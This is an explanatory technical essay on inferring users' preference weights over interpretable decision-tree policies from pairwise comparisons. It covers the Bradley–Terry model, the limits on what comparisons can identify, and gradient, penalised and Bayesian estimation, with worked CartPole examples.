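# Recovering users' preferences among interpretable policies, and whether simulated users can stand in for people

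## What does it mean to recover a user's preferences about a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the goal of training is to find a policy that produces as much reward as possible over time. The policy is often a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can read it. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and follow, here usually a decision tree.

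Several decision trees will often do a job about equally well, but people may still prefer one to another. Recovering a user's preferences means working out, from the user's choices between policies, how much each property of a policy matters to that user.

### A tree that balances a pole

CartPole is a standard small test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole on it upright. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set-up. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip), and the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays upright. A run ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the screen or 200 steps have passed. A later version, CartPole-v1, allows 500 steps.

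A decision-tree policy turns those four numbers into a push. The reader starts at the top, compares one of the numbers with a cut-off, follows the branch for "true" or "false", and repeats this until the path ends in a leaf, which names an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show a CartPole tree with only four leaves. In words, its paths come to this:

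- If the pole leans left and is turning left, push left.
- If it leans right and is turning right, push right.
- In the other two cases, where lean and turn disagree, push towards the side on which the pole leans.

Pushing the cart left swings the pole back to the right, which is why the first rule works. The verbal rules round the tree's exact numerical cut-offs. With up to 16 leaves, trees from Vos and Verwer's training method averaged 493.75 points out of 500, and a neural network trained with a standard algorithm averaged 492.62, so using a readable policy did not lower the score. On a harder variant, in which the pole starts out hanging down, good performance took 64 leaves or more, and Vos and Verwer concede that even a tree capped at 32 leaves may be too large to interpret in full. The cap matters because a person can trace a path through a small tree by hand and can understand each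 test on its own, according to *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training tree policies.

### Equal reward, different trees

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained decision trees with depths (the number of tests on the longest path) from 2 to 9 to imitate a neural network on the 200-step CartPole. Every ordinary tree except the one of depth 3 reached the maximum reward of 200, within the margin of error. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, while one of depth 9 can have 512. These two trees earn about the same reward, but anyone who has to check them by hand would notice the difference in size.

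Policies that perform equally well can differ greatly in size and in how long they take to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares two ways of extracting a decision tree from a network that plays Pong. Both trees got a perfect score, but one had 769 nodes and the other had 7,967. Checking how far an input could shift before the chosen action changed took under 3 seconds per input on the smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the larger one.

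People might care about more than a policy's size. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, point out that among policies with similar performance, some may be fairer, easier to audit, or easier for a person to step in and change. A clinician might want a diagnostic tree to be shallow, or to test a sign that clinicians already trust. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which prunes trees and plots reward against number of leaves, also notes that leaf count may be an insufficient measure of readability, since a larger tree built from clearly understandable attributes can be easier to read than a smaller one.

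A preference for smaller trees cannot be built into training through a reward computed only from states and actions. Vos and Verwer, for example, simplify every finished tree by replacing any node whose leaves all name the same action with a single leaf. The smaller tree visits the same states and takes the same actions as the original, so any such reward gives both the same total. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) confirms that training itself can produce policies with identical observable behaviour and different internals. Milani and colleagues also note that a limit on total size is hard to split into limits for the parts. Whether the left branch can have ten nodes depends on how many the right branch has used.

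Unlike tree size, fairness does depend on behaviour, but it has to be judged over a series of actions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) imagines 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan ships 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B; another ships 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both countries end with 40,000 doses under either plan, yet the second looks fairer, and no single shipment can be called fair or unfair without a record of the others. The paper scores a whole run from its history and defines a policy's fairness as the expected score over its runs. It also shows that step-by-step methods can be used again if the agent is given a memory of what it has already handed out. The obstacle for fairness is therefore that the state leaves out this record. Memory would not help with tree size, because the tidied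 and untidied trees also have the same history.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are rankings of policies that no reward based only on the current step can reproduce. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example, the task "always go in the same direction". Under such a reward, if always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is a policy that goes left in some places and right in others, which the task forbids.

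### Features and weights

The alternative is to score the policy as a whole. One first describes it by a short list of policy features, which are measurable properties of the entire policy. For CartPole, Milani and colleagues use four: reward (0 to 500), depth (0 to 10), number of leaves (1 to 1,024), and whether the tree tests one particular state variable (0 or 1). Write the list as a vector *f*. The user's utility for the policy is then a weighted sum:

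v = θ·f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ_d f_d

The numbers θ are the preference weights. A positive weight means the user wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means the user wants less of it.

Suppose three invented CartPole trees are described by three features: reward as a share of 500, depth as a share of 10, and whether the tree tests the cart's position. User 1, with weights (0.75, −0.25, 0), cares mostly about reward, slightly prefers shallower trees, and doesn't care whether the tree tests position. User 2, with weights (0.25, −0.5, −0.25), wants a tree that fits on a small card and distrusts the position sensor.

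| Tree | Reward | Depth | Tests position | f | Utility, user 1 | Utility, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 6 | yes | (1.00, 0.6, 1) | 0.600 | −0.300 |
| B | 450 | 2 | no | (0.90, 0.2, 0) | **0.625** | **0.125** |
| C | 490 | 3 | yes | (0.98, 0.3, 1) | **0.660** | −0.155 |

User 1 does best with C and user 2 with B. Tree A has the highest reward, so a method that used reward alone would choose it, although it is the worst of the three for both users. For user 1, moving from A to C reduces reward by 10 points, which lowers utility by 0.015, and removes three levels of depth, which raises utility by 0.075.

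Recovery reverses this calculation by estimating θ from the features and the user's choices. The estimate may predict the choices correctly without matching the weights exactly. For example, a user with weights (0.7, −0.3, 0) would rank the three trees in the same order as user 1. The two users would disagree only on a close trade, such as one extra level of depth for 20 more points of reward, which user 1 would accept and the other would refuse. Whether that difference matters depends on which trees are available.

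In using a linear form, Milani and colleagues assume that the features are known in advance and capture everything about the policy that bears on the user's judgement. If a user cares about something not covered by these features, no setting of θ will express it. Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because one can represent a preference with a threshold by adding a feature such as "deeper than four levels". Milani and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval policy with weights of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness, and read it as a company that puts fairness first. That reading holds only if the two features have comparable ranges. A weight of 0.3 on a reward that goes up to 500 would have far more influence than a weight of 0.8 on a feature that goes up to 1.

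### Judging a policy and judging a run

Much of the work on learning from human choices studies preferences between trajectories rather than policies. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run, from start to finish. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, compare pairs of simulated jet flights and learn a reward function that gives the preferred flights higher total reward. This is a sensible way to learn what counts as good flying, because the quality of the flying is visible in the flight. It cannot recover a preference for shallow trees, because a tree's depth is not visible in a run. A single run is also weak evidence of how a policy behaves on average. A person who chooses between policies may be responding to their structure, their typical performance, or both.

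Bewley and colleagues also learn a tree, but theirs is an interpretable model of preferences rather than a policy. Its tests sort moments of flight into better and worse, so an expert can read what the evaluator seems to value. An agent trained on those scores decides how to move the controls. Either the preference model or the policy can be readable without the other. In the work of Milani and colleagues, both are readable: the policy is a decision tree, and the preference model is one weight per feature, short enough for the user to look over and dispute.

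### Simulated users

Most tests of these methods replace people with simulated users, which are programs that answer comparisons. The experimenter chooses the weights θ, called the ground truth, and gives them to the program but not to the learning method. When shown two trees, the program computes the utility of each and picks one using a response model. This is typically the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of the difference in utility.

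To test PASTEL, their algorithm that alternates between learning preferences and generating new trees, Milani and colleagues built 35 such users for each of two environments. Each user's weights were multiples of 0.25 whose absolute values summed to 1. Ignoring signs, there are exactly 35 ways to assign such weights to four features, which implies that each feature had one fixed direction. If so, the users differed in how much they cared about depth, for example, but not in whether they liked it.

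When the simulated user is a program with known preferences, researchers can measure how far the estimated weights are from the true ones and how much utility the recommended policy gives up. A model learned from a person can be checked only against more of that person's answers, which are noisy themselves. Researchers can also repeat a simulated experiment hundreds of times, changing the noise while keeping everything else fixed. Bewley and colleagues give these reasons for using simulated evaluators, along with the cost and logistics of getting enough answers from real pilots. Milani and colleagues add an ethical reason, which is that they did not want to burden people with a study before the method justified one.

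But the experimenter invents the simulated user's preferences. In one of Bewley and colleagues' tasks, following another jet, the simulated evaluator penalises distance, closing speed and misalignment by fixed amounts, and they say that many other formulas would have been equally reasonable. They also call an evaluator who never errs unrealistic, so they run extra tests with noisy and short-sighted ones. Even with noise, the test is circular when the simulated user computes its answers from the same features and response model that the learning method assumes. A good score then shows that the method can solve the problem it was built for, but not whether real people's answers fit those assumptions.

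### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual terms for describing how close a test is to real use.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity or tree depth, and shows that a method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models, but they also accept it when a method is immature or a human study would be unethical. Milani and colleagues describe their experiments as functionally grounded.

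In human-grounded evaluation, real people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) gives a cart-pole example in which the question is whether the cart goes left or right, given a tree and a state with pole velocity 0.1, pole angle −0.2 and cart position 0.3. Lay people can take part, which makes such studies cheaper and larger. Asking volunteers which of two CartPole trees they prefer would be a human-grounded evaluation.

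In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the system try it on the real task or a part of it. For example, doctors might use it to make diagnoses. This is the most expensive kind of evaluation and the most direct, because it measures how well the system serves its purpose. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim want it to include how much an explanation written by a person helps with the same task.

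They list the links between these levels as open problems, starting with which proxies suit which real applications. A result with simulated users is at the functional level, so two questions need separate answers. One is how closely a method's estimates match the true weights when those are known, given the number of comparisons and the amount of noise in the answers. The other is transfer, or whether a method that recovers a simulated user's weights will also recover what a person wants.

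## What can choices between policies reveal about the preferences behind them?

Some facts about a user's preferences stay hidden no matter how many comparisons the user answers. The response model, which describes how a user's answers depend on their utilities, determines which facts these are, so this section begins with the model that most simulated users follow.

### From a utility gap to a probability

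Written out for two trees A and B, the Bradley–Terry model is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v_A − v_B)))

If two trees have equal utility, the user picks each half the time. The factor β measures how consistently the user picks the tree with higher utility. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and when β is large the user almost always picks the better tree.

User 2 in the CartPole example gave tree B a utility of 0.125 and tree C a utility of −0.155, a gap of 0.28. The same gap produces very different answers at three values of β:

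| β | β × gap | Chance that user 2 picks B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 20 | 5.60 | 99.6% |

The formula also runs backwards:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(v_A − v_B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If user 2 picks B in 80 of 100 repeats, β times the gap is about 1.4.

NYU Stern's lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* note that choices reveal only rankings, which is true of a user who never errs. A user who errs more often when two policies are closer in utility also reveals how close they are. At β = 5, user 1 would pick C over A 57% of the time and C over B 54% of the time. The log-odds are 0.30 and 0.175, which are in the same ratio as the utility gaps of 0.060 and 0.035. However, this extra information depends on the exact shape of the logistic curve, which is an assumption.

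### What no number of answers can settle

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its answers is enough to infer a reward function equivalent in behaviour to the true one. An infinite, exhaustive set of choices between policies would not fully determine θ.

Since utility is θ·f, the exponent in the formula is (βθ)·(f_A − f_B), so β and θ appear only as a product. User 2 has weights (0.25, −0.5, −0.25). With β = 5, the product is (1.25, −2.5, −1.25). A user with weights twice as large and β = 2.5 has the same product, and so the same answer probabilities for every pair of trees. So no set of answers can show whether a user is consistent because they care a lot or because they answer carefully.

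The answers fix the direction of θ, meaning the ratios between the weights. For user 2, the weight on depth is twice the size of the weight on reward (on the scaled features) and has the opposite sign. The direction is enough to choose a policy, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies. But it doesn't show whether one user cares more about tree depth than another user does.

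By convention, researchers can fix the total size of the weights, as Milani and colleagues do, so that β describes consistency, or set β to 1 so that the length of θ describes it. Theoretical results need a similar step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), for example, takes β as given in its theorem on what a noisily rational agent's behaviour reveals about its reward function.

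Choices also can't reveal a constant added to every tree's utility, because adding 10 to each one, for example, leaves the differences between them the same. For this reason, the statistics package Stata estimates one fewer intercept than there are alternatives. Unless the question includes a "neither" option, a user who would happily work with any of the trees could give the same answers as a user who would refuse them all. A feature with the same value in every tree shown also acts as a constant. If all the trees test the cart's position, we can't tell from the answers how much the user minds that.

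### Depth and leaf count

Features that vary can still be impossible to separate if they vary together. Depth and number of leaves are an example, because a binary tree of depth k has between k + 1 and 2^k leaves.

Suppose an experimenter shows only full trees, some with 3 levels and 8 leaves and others with 4 levels and 16 leaves. Any two trees that differ in size then differ by one level and eight leaves, so the answers depend on the two weights only through the sum θ_depth + 8θ_leaves. Suppose this sum is −0.4, with levels and leaves measured in raw counts and β set to 1. One user might lose 0.4 for each extra level and not care about leaves, while another might lose 0.05 for each extra leaf and not care about levels. Both users would have the same answer probabilities on every question in the experiment.

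Suppose both users choose between two trees that earn the same reward, a lopsided tree with 7 levels and 8 leaves and a full tree with 3 levels and 8 leaves. The four extra levels lower the lopsided tree's utility for the first user by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so this user picks the full tree 83% of the time. The second user picks at random.

The same thing happens whenever some non-zero vector w satisfies w·(f_A − f_B) = 0 for every pair shown, because θ and θ + w then predict identical answers. In the example, w is 8 for depth and −1 for leaves. Showing full trees of many depths would help, because the number of leaves grows much faster than the depth. It wouldn't help if the feature were the base-2 logarithm of the leaf count, because in a full tree that logarithm equals the depth.

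If the user will only ever choose among full trees of these two sizes, the ambiguity is harmless, because both sets of weights lead to the same recommendation. Once lopsided trees become available, the recommendations differ.

### When the answers do not fit the model

So far the user has followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what a fitted Bradley–Terry model recovers when choices don't follow it. Each record in their data contains a context, the option that won and the option that lost. From these records they define the conditional preference distribution, which gives, for each pair of options in each context, the probability that one beats the other, given that someone compared them. If a user compares trees B and C 100 times and picks B 80 times, the estimated probability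 that B beats C is 0.8. This probability is defined whether or not the user has anything like a utility.

Bradley–Terry can represent these probabilities if and only if each option can be given a positive number h, its strength, such that the odds of A beating B equal h_A / h_B. The option's score is then ln h, which is β times its utility, up to a constant. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A beating C must be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A user who picks A over C only 80% of the time violates the model, even though their choices consistently rank A above B and B above C.

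Pukdee and colleagues also say that Bradley–Terry fits if, within each context, the winner is drawn from a "good" source and the loser is drawn independently from a "bad" one. They warn that it may fit badly when, for example, someone produces the winning response by editing the losing one. Independence isn't necessary, though, because a simulated Bradley–Terry user can compare a tree with a pruned copy of that tree and still give answers that obey the rule about odds.

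What happens when no set of scores fits? The usual fitting method picks the scores that minimise the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the observed answer). The proof of what this achieves has three steps:

1. Collect all the answers about the same pair. That pair's contribution to the average is the cross-entropy between the true probability ω and the model's probability p, which is −ω ln p − (1 − ω) ln(1 − p), multiplied by how often the pair comes up.
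2. Split the cross-entropy into two parts. One is the entropy of ω, which measures how unpredictable the user is. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from ω to p, which is zero when p equals ω and positive otherwise.
3. Drop the entropy, since no choice of scores can change it.

Fitting therefore minimises the average KL divergence between the user's probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. This is called a KL projection onto the Bradley–Terry family. If the user follows the model, the best fit reproduces the true probabilities for every pair that appears. If not, it gives the closest Bradley–Terry user, where closeness depends on which pairs the experimenter asked about.

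### A user who goes round in circles

Take a user who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, and suppose the three pairs come up equally often. Call the scores a, b and c. The three gaps a − b, b − c and c − a always sum to zero. For each pair, the loss as a function of its gap d is

g(d) = −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function. The curve g is strictly convex, so the average of g over the three gaps is at least g of the average gap. The average gap is zero, and g(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss reaches this minimum only when all three gaps are zero, so the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

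A user who flips a coin would get these same scores, so anyone who looked only at the estimated scores would conclude that this user had no preference among the trees. The difference between the two users is visible only in their answers. A model that knew the true 80% probabilities would have an average loss of 0.500 per answer. The fitted model's average loss is 0.193 higher, and more data cannot remove that gap.

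If the experimenter never asks about C and A, the same preferences produce a clear ranking instead of a three-way tie. The model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with A ahead of B by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and B ahead of C by the same amount. It then predicts that the user will pick A over C 94% of the time, but the user actually does so 20% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data, using one set of preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and another that violated it but had the same projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the shared target for both sets, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second. Estimates can converge as data accumulate and still describe the user poorly, which is a reason to check predictions on new answers as well.

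### Margin and connectivity

With finite data, how well a fitted model ranks new pairs depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two options' true scores. A small estimation error can easily reverse the order of two trees whose scores are nearly equal, but not of two whose scores are far apart. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that ranking accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose margin is at least k, minus a penalty that shrinks as k, the connectivity or the number of comparisons grows.

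When scores are weighted sums of features, connectivity is calculated from the difference f_A − f_B for each training pair. Each difference is multiplied by its own transpose to get a matrix, and these matrices are averaged over all the pairs. Connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the average, after rescaling by how much the features vary in the test data. In the example with full trees, the difference in size was always (1, 8), which gives the matrix with rows (1, 8) and (8, 64). Its smallest eigenvalue is zero, in the direction (8, −1), which is the same trade between depth and leaves that the answers could not settle. With zero connectivity, the bound guarantees nothing. Real sets of trees will usually be less extreme, with a small but positive eigenvalue, so the two weights can in principle be separated, but only with a great many answers.

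The experiments broadly support the theory. Pukdee and colleagues raised the smallest margin by spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order, and accuracy on small samples rose substantially. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They also trained a scoring model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of language-model responses, then tested all four models on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity. Its accuracy was 78.4%, higher than that of two models with larger margins and much lower connectivity (74.0% and 74.8%). The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%. Four datasets are limited evidence, and the test labels came from another model, but the results are consistent with the bound.

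### Preferences or mistakes?

All of this assumes that users' errors are random deviations from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

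Their first result is almost trivial to prove. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, namely the one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Perfect knowledge of what a person does therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three extreme explanations always fit:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
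- The person wants the opposite, and gets it wrong every time.

The last of these has a direct counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model. The product βθ stays the same if both β and θ change sign, so a user who likes shallow trees and usually picks the better option gives the same answers as a user who likes deep trees and usually picks the worse one. Researchers exclude the second user by assuming that β is positive, which is surely right for nearly everyone but isn't derived from the answers.

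Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's very confident bet. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that Bob's hand is better.

The simplest explanation of a person's choices may not reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The three extreme explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because each takes only a few short operations to construct from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost no length, so simplicity cannot separate a sensible account of a person from its reverse. These results hold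 for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the extreme ones, because a full description of human biases would need so much detail.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can be inferred, but only with what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they err. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but several results suggest that fairly modest ones are enough.

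Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is well and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is ill. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the probability at which the doctor switches reveals c. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would act alike and their choices would not reveal c. The doctor may also be suboptimal, for example by ignoring some of the patient's data. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover c exactly if the observer knows which kinds of rule the doctor considers. Under a smoothness condition, the observer only needs to know a family of possible sets of rules. Similarly, if one tree is better than another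 on every feature the user might care about, choosing between them does not reveal how the user trades one feature against another.

Economists have found other assumptions that allow preferences to be inferred from choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) say that inferring preferences from noisy choices requires assumptions about the distribution of the noise, but show that a simple condition on response times can replace those assumptions. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) find that plausible restrictions identify preferences partly or fully even when people's choices change with arbitrary details of presentation.

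An assumption about errors will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one affects the inferred weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for methods that learn from demonstrations. They show that in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce an error in the weights of more than half the largest possible size, measured as squared distance. Their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also show that if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the weights, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. Roughly, this condition means that once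 increasing a weight has made an action less attractive, increasing it further cannot make the action attractive again. They found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that does not.

Systematic errors in people's choices do the most harm to inference about their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating people as noisily rational when they have a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, badly harmed inference in random decision problems and a driving task. Assuming the right type of bias was in many cases much better, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Learning the bias from data is harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that a learned planner could beat a wrong assumption, but that the loss from the approximations needed to learn it outweighed the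 gain.

A person choosing between two trees does not have to plan anything, and it is reasonable to assume that they try to name the one they prefer, but they can still misjudge what they see. Suppose a user keeps rejecting deep trees because they look messier on the screen than they are to use. The estimated θ will contain a large negative weight on depth, just as it would for a user who had worked with deep trees for years and disliked them. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two users. That would require other evidence, such as their choices after they had used both trees.

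## How are preference weights estimated from comparisons?

The usual approach is to find the weights θ that make the user's answers most probable, using the Bradley–Terry model to calculate the probability of each answer.

### The likelihood and its gradient

For comparison i, let x_i = f_A − f_B be the difference between the features of the two trees, and let o_i be 1 if the user picked A and 0 if the user picked B. With β set to 1, the model's probability that the user picks A is p_i = σ(θ·x_i), where σ is the logistic function. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

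ℓ(θ) = Σ [o_i ln p_i + (1 − o_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

This is logistic regression on feature differences. It has no intercept, because swapping the two trees must turn p into 1 − p.

To see how ℓ changes with θ, write z for θ·x. The derivative of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of ln(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). An answer therefore contributes 1 − p if the user picked A and −p if the user picked B, and o − p covers both cases. Since z changes with θ at the rate x, the gradient is

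∇ℓ = Σ (o_i − p_i) x_i

Each term is the error in the prediction multiplied by the feature difference. In PASTEL, Milani and colleagues apply one term at a time, as each answer arrives:

θ ← θ + α(o − p)x

The step size α controls how far each answer moves the estimate. The estimate moves more after a surprising answer and hardly at all after one it predicted with near certainty.

The log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum a search finds is also a global maximum. Many sets of weights can still share that maximum, as happens when the depth and leaf count of the trees always vary together.

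### One step, worked through

Suppose a user's true weights on three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the estimate starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The user compares two trees whose features differ by x = (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) and picks the first.

1. The estimated utility gap is (0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0, so p = 0.5.
2. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. With α = 0.2, the step is 0.2 × 0.5 × x = (0.04, −0.05, 0.01), and the new estimate is (0.373, 0.283, 0.343).

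A common way to score the result is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, which suits this problem because the answers determine only the direction of the weight vector θ.

| | Estimate | Cosine similarity to the truth | Angle |
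|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.937 | 20.5° |
| After a step with α = 0.2 | (0.373, 0.283, 0.343) | 0.950 | 18.1° |
| After a step with α = 1 | (0.533, 0.083, 0.383) | 0.902 | 25.5° |

Both steps move the estimate in the same direction, but the larger one goes too far, cutting the second weight to 0.083 when the true value is 0.3. For this answer, the best step size is 1/3, and any step size above about 0.69 makes the estimate worse than before.

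Even the small step, with α = 0.2, helped partly by luck. The true utility gap is only 0.07, so at β = 1 the user picks the first tree just 51.7% of the time. If the user had picked the second tree, the step would have lowered the similarity to 0.911. The average similarity over the two possible answers is 0.931, which is below the starting value. For a user with β = 20, who picks the first tree 80% of the time, the average is 0.943. The right step size therefore depends on how noisy the user is, and it is often reduced as answers accumulate so the errors average out.

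A high cosine similarity can also mislead. With three features and no negative weights, the equal-weights guess scores at least 0.577 whatever the true weights are. In the example, the step with α = 0.2 raised the similarity but wrongly put the third feature ahead of the second. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the straight-line distance D between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Since D² = 2 − 2cos, the paper's target of D = 0.05 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.99875, or an angle of less than 3 degrees.

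### Adding a penalty

One can also fit θ to all the answers together instead of taking one step per answer. Plain maximum likelihood has no finite estimate when some θ gives the chosen tree the higher utility in every comparison, because scaling up that θ always makes every answer more probable. This always happens after a single informative answer, and often after a few answers from a consistent user.

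Regularised maximum likelihood solves the problem by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a starting guess θ₀, which is often zero:

maximise ℓ(θ) − (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|²

In the worked example, with equal weights as θ₀ and λ = 5, the best estimate is θ₀ + 0.098x, almost exactly where the step with α = 0.2 ended up. With λ = 1, the estimate moves to θ₀ + 0.453x and the similarity drops to 0.914. So after one answer, a weak penalty lowers the similarity just as a large step does. The two methods differ as answers accumulate, because the log-likelihood gains a term with every answer while the penalty stays the same size, so the starting guess matters less and less.

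### Keeping a distribution over the weights

The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before any answers, that θ follows a normal distribution centred on θ₀ with variance 1/λ in every direction. Bayesian estimation makes such an assumption explicit by starting with a distribution over θ, called the prior. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by the probability that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

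Suppose there are only four candidates, all equally likely at first, and β = 5. The user picks the first tree in two comparisons, the one with x = (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) and then another with x = (−0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

| Candidate θ | Prior | Probability of answer 1 | After answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | After answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the truth | 25% | 0.59 | 27% | 0.54 | 29% |
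| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 25% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.66 | 30% |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 25% | 0.80 | 37% | 0.30 | 22% |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 25% | 0.27 | 12% | 0.77 | 19% |

The first answer favours a wrong candidate, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the second makes that candidate less probable than it was at the start. After both answers, equal weights are the most probable candidate, and the true weights are one percentage point less probable. A method that reported only the most probable candidate would not show how close the two are.

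In practice θ is continuous, so the calculation needs either a large sample of candidates or an approximation. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature there, which for linear utility is

λI + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. A comparison that could go either way has p(1 − p) = 0.25, while one with a 99% favourite has about 0.01. For the same feature difference, the close comparison therefore adds about 25 times as much to the curvature, and more curvature means a narrower posterior.

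The remaining spread shows how far to trust a recommendation. For the two trees in the first comparison, candidates that now hold 51% of the probability score the first tree higher, candidates that hold 19% score the second higher, and the equal-weights candidate scores them equally. This much disagreement is a reason to ask more questions before recommending anything, and the spread also helps to decide which questions to ask. Milani and colleagues keep several separate estimates for a similar purpose. The spread stays as wide as it was in the prior in directions that the comparisons never tested, such as the trade-off between depth and leaves among full trees.

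A wide posterior can also reflect real hesitation in the people making the comparisons. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, learned preferences from people who compared a robot's throws at two baskets. Confidence in the learned preferences was much lower for one group, whose members were unsure how to judge throws that landed between the baskets. A narrow posterior can still be misleading if the feature list or the response model is wrong.

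### Why the features need a common scale

In the CartPole experiments of Milani and colleagues, leaf count ranges from 1 to 1,024, while another feature is either 0 or 1. Suppose two trees differ by 500 leaves and by 1 on the binary feature. Each update is proportional to the feature difference x, so without rescaling, the weight on leaves changes 500 times as much as the other weight. With α = 0.2 and an error of 0.5, the weight on leaves changes by 50. If the next two trees differed by 10 leaves, that change would shift the estimated difference in their utility by 500, and the predicted probability would be practically 0 or 1.

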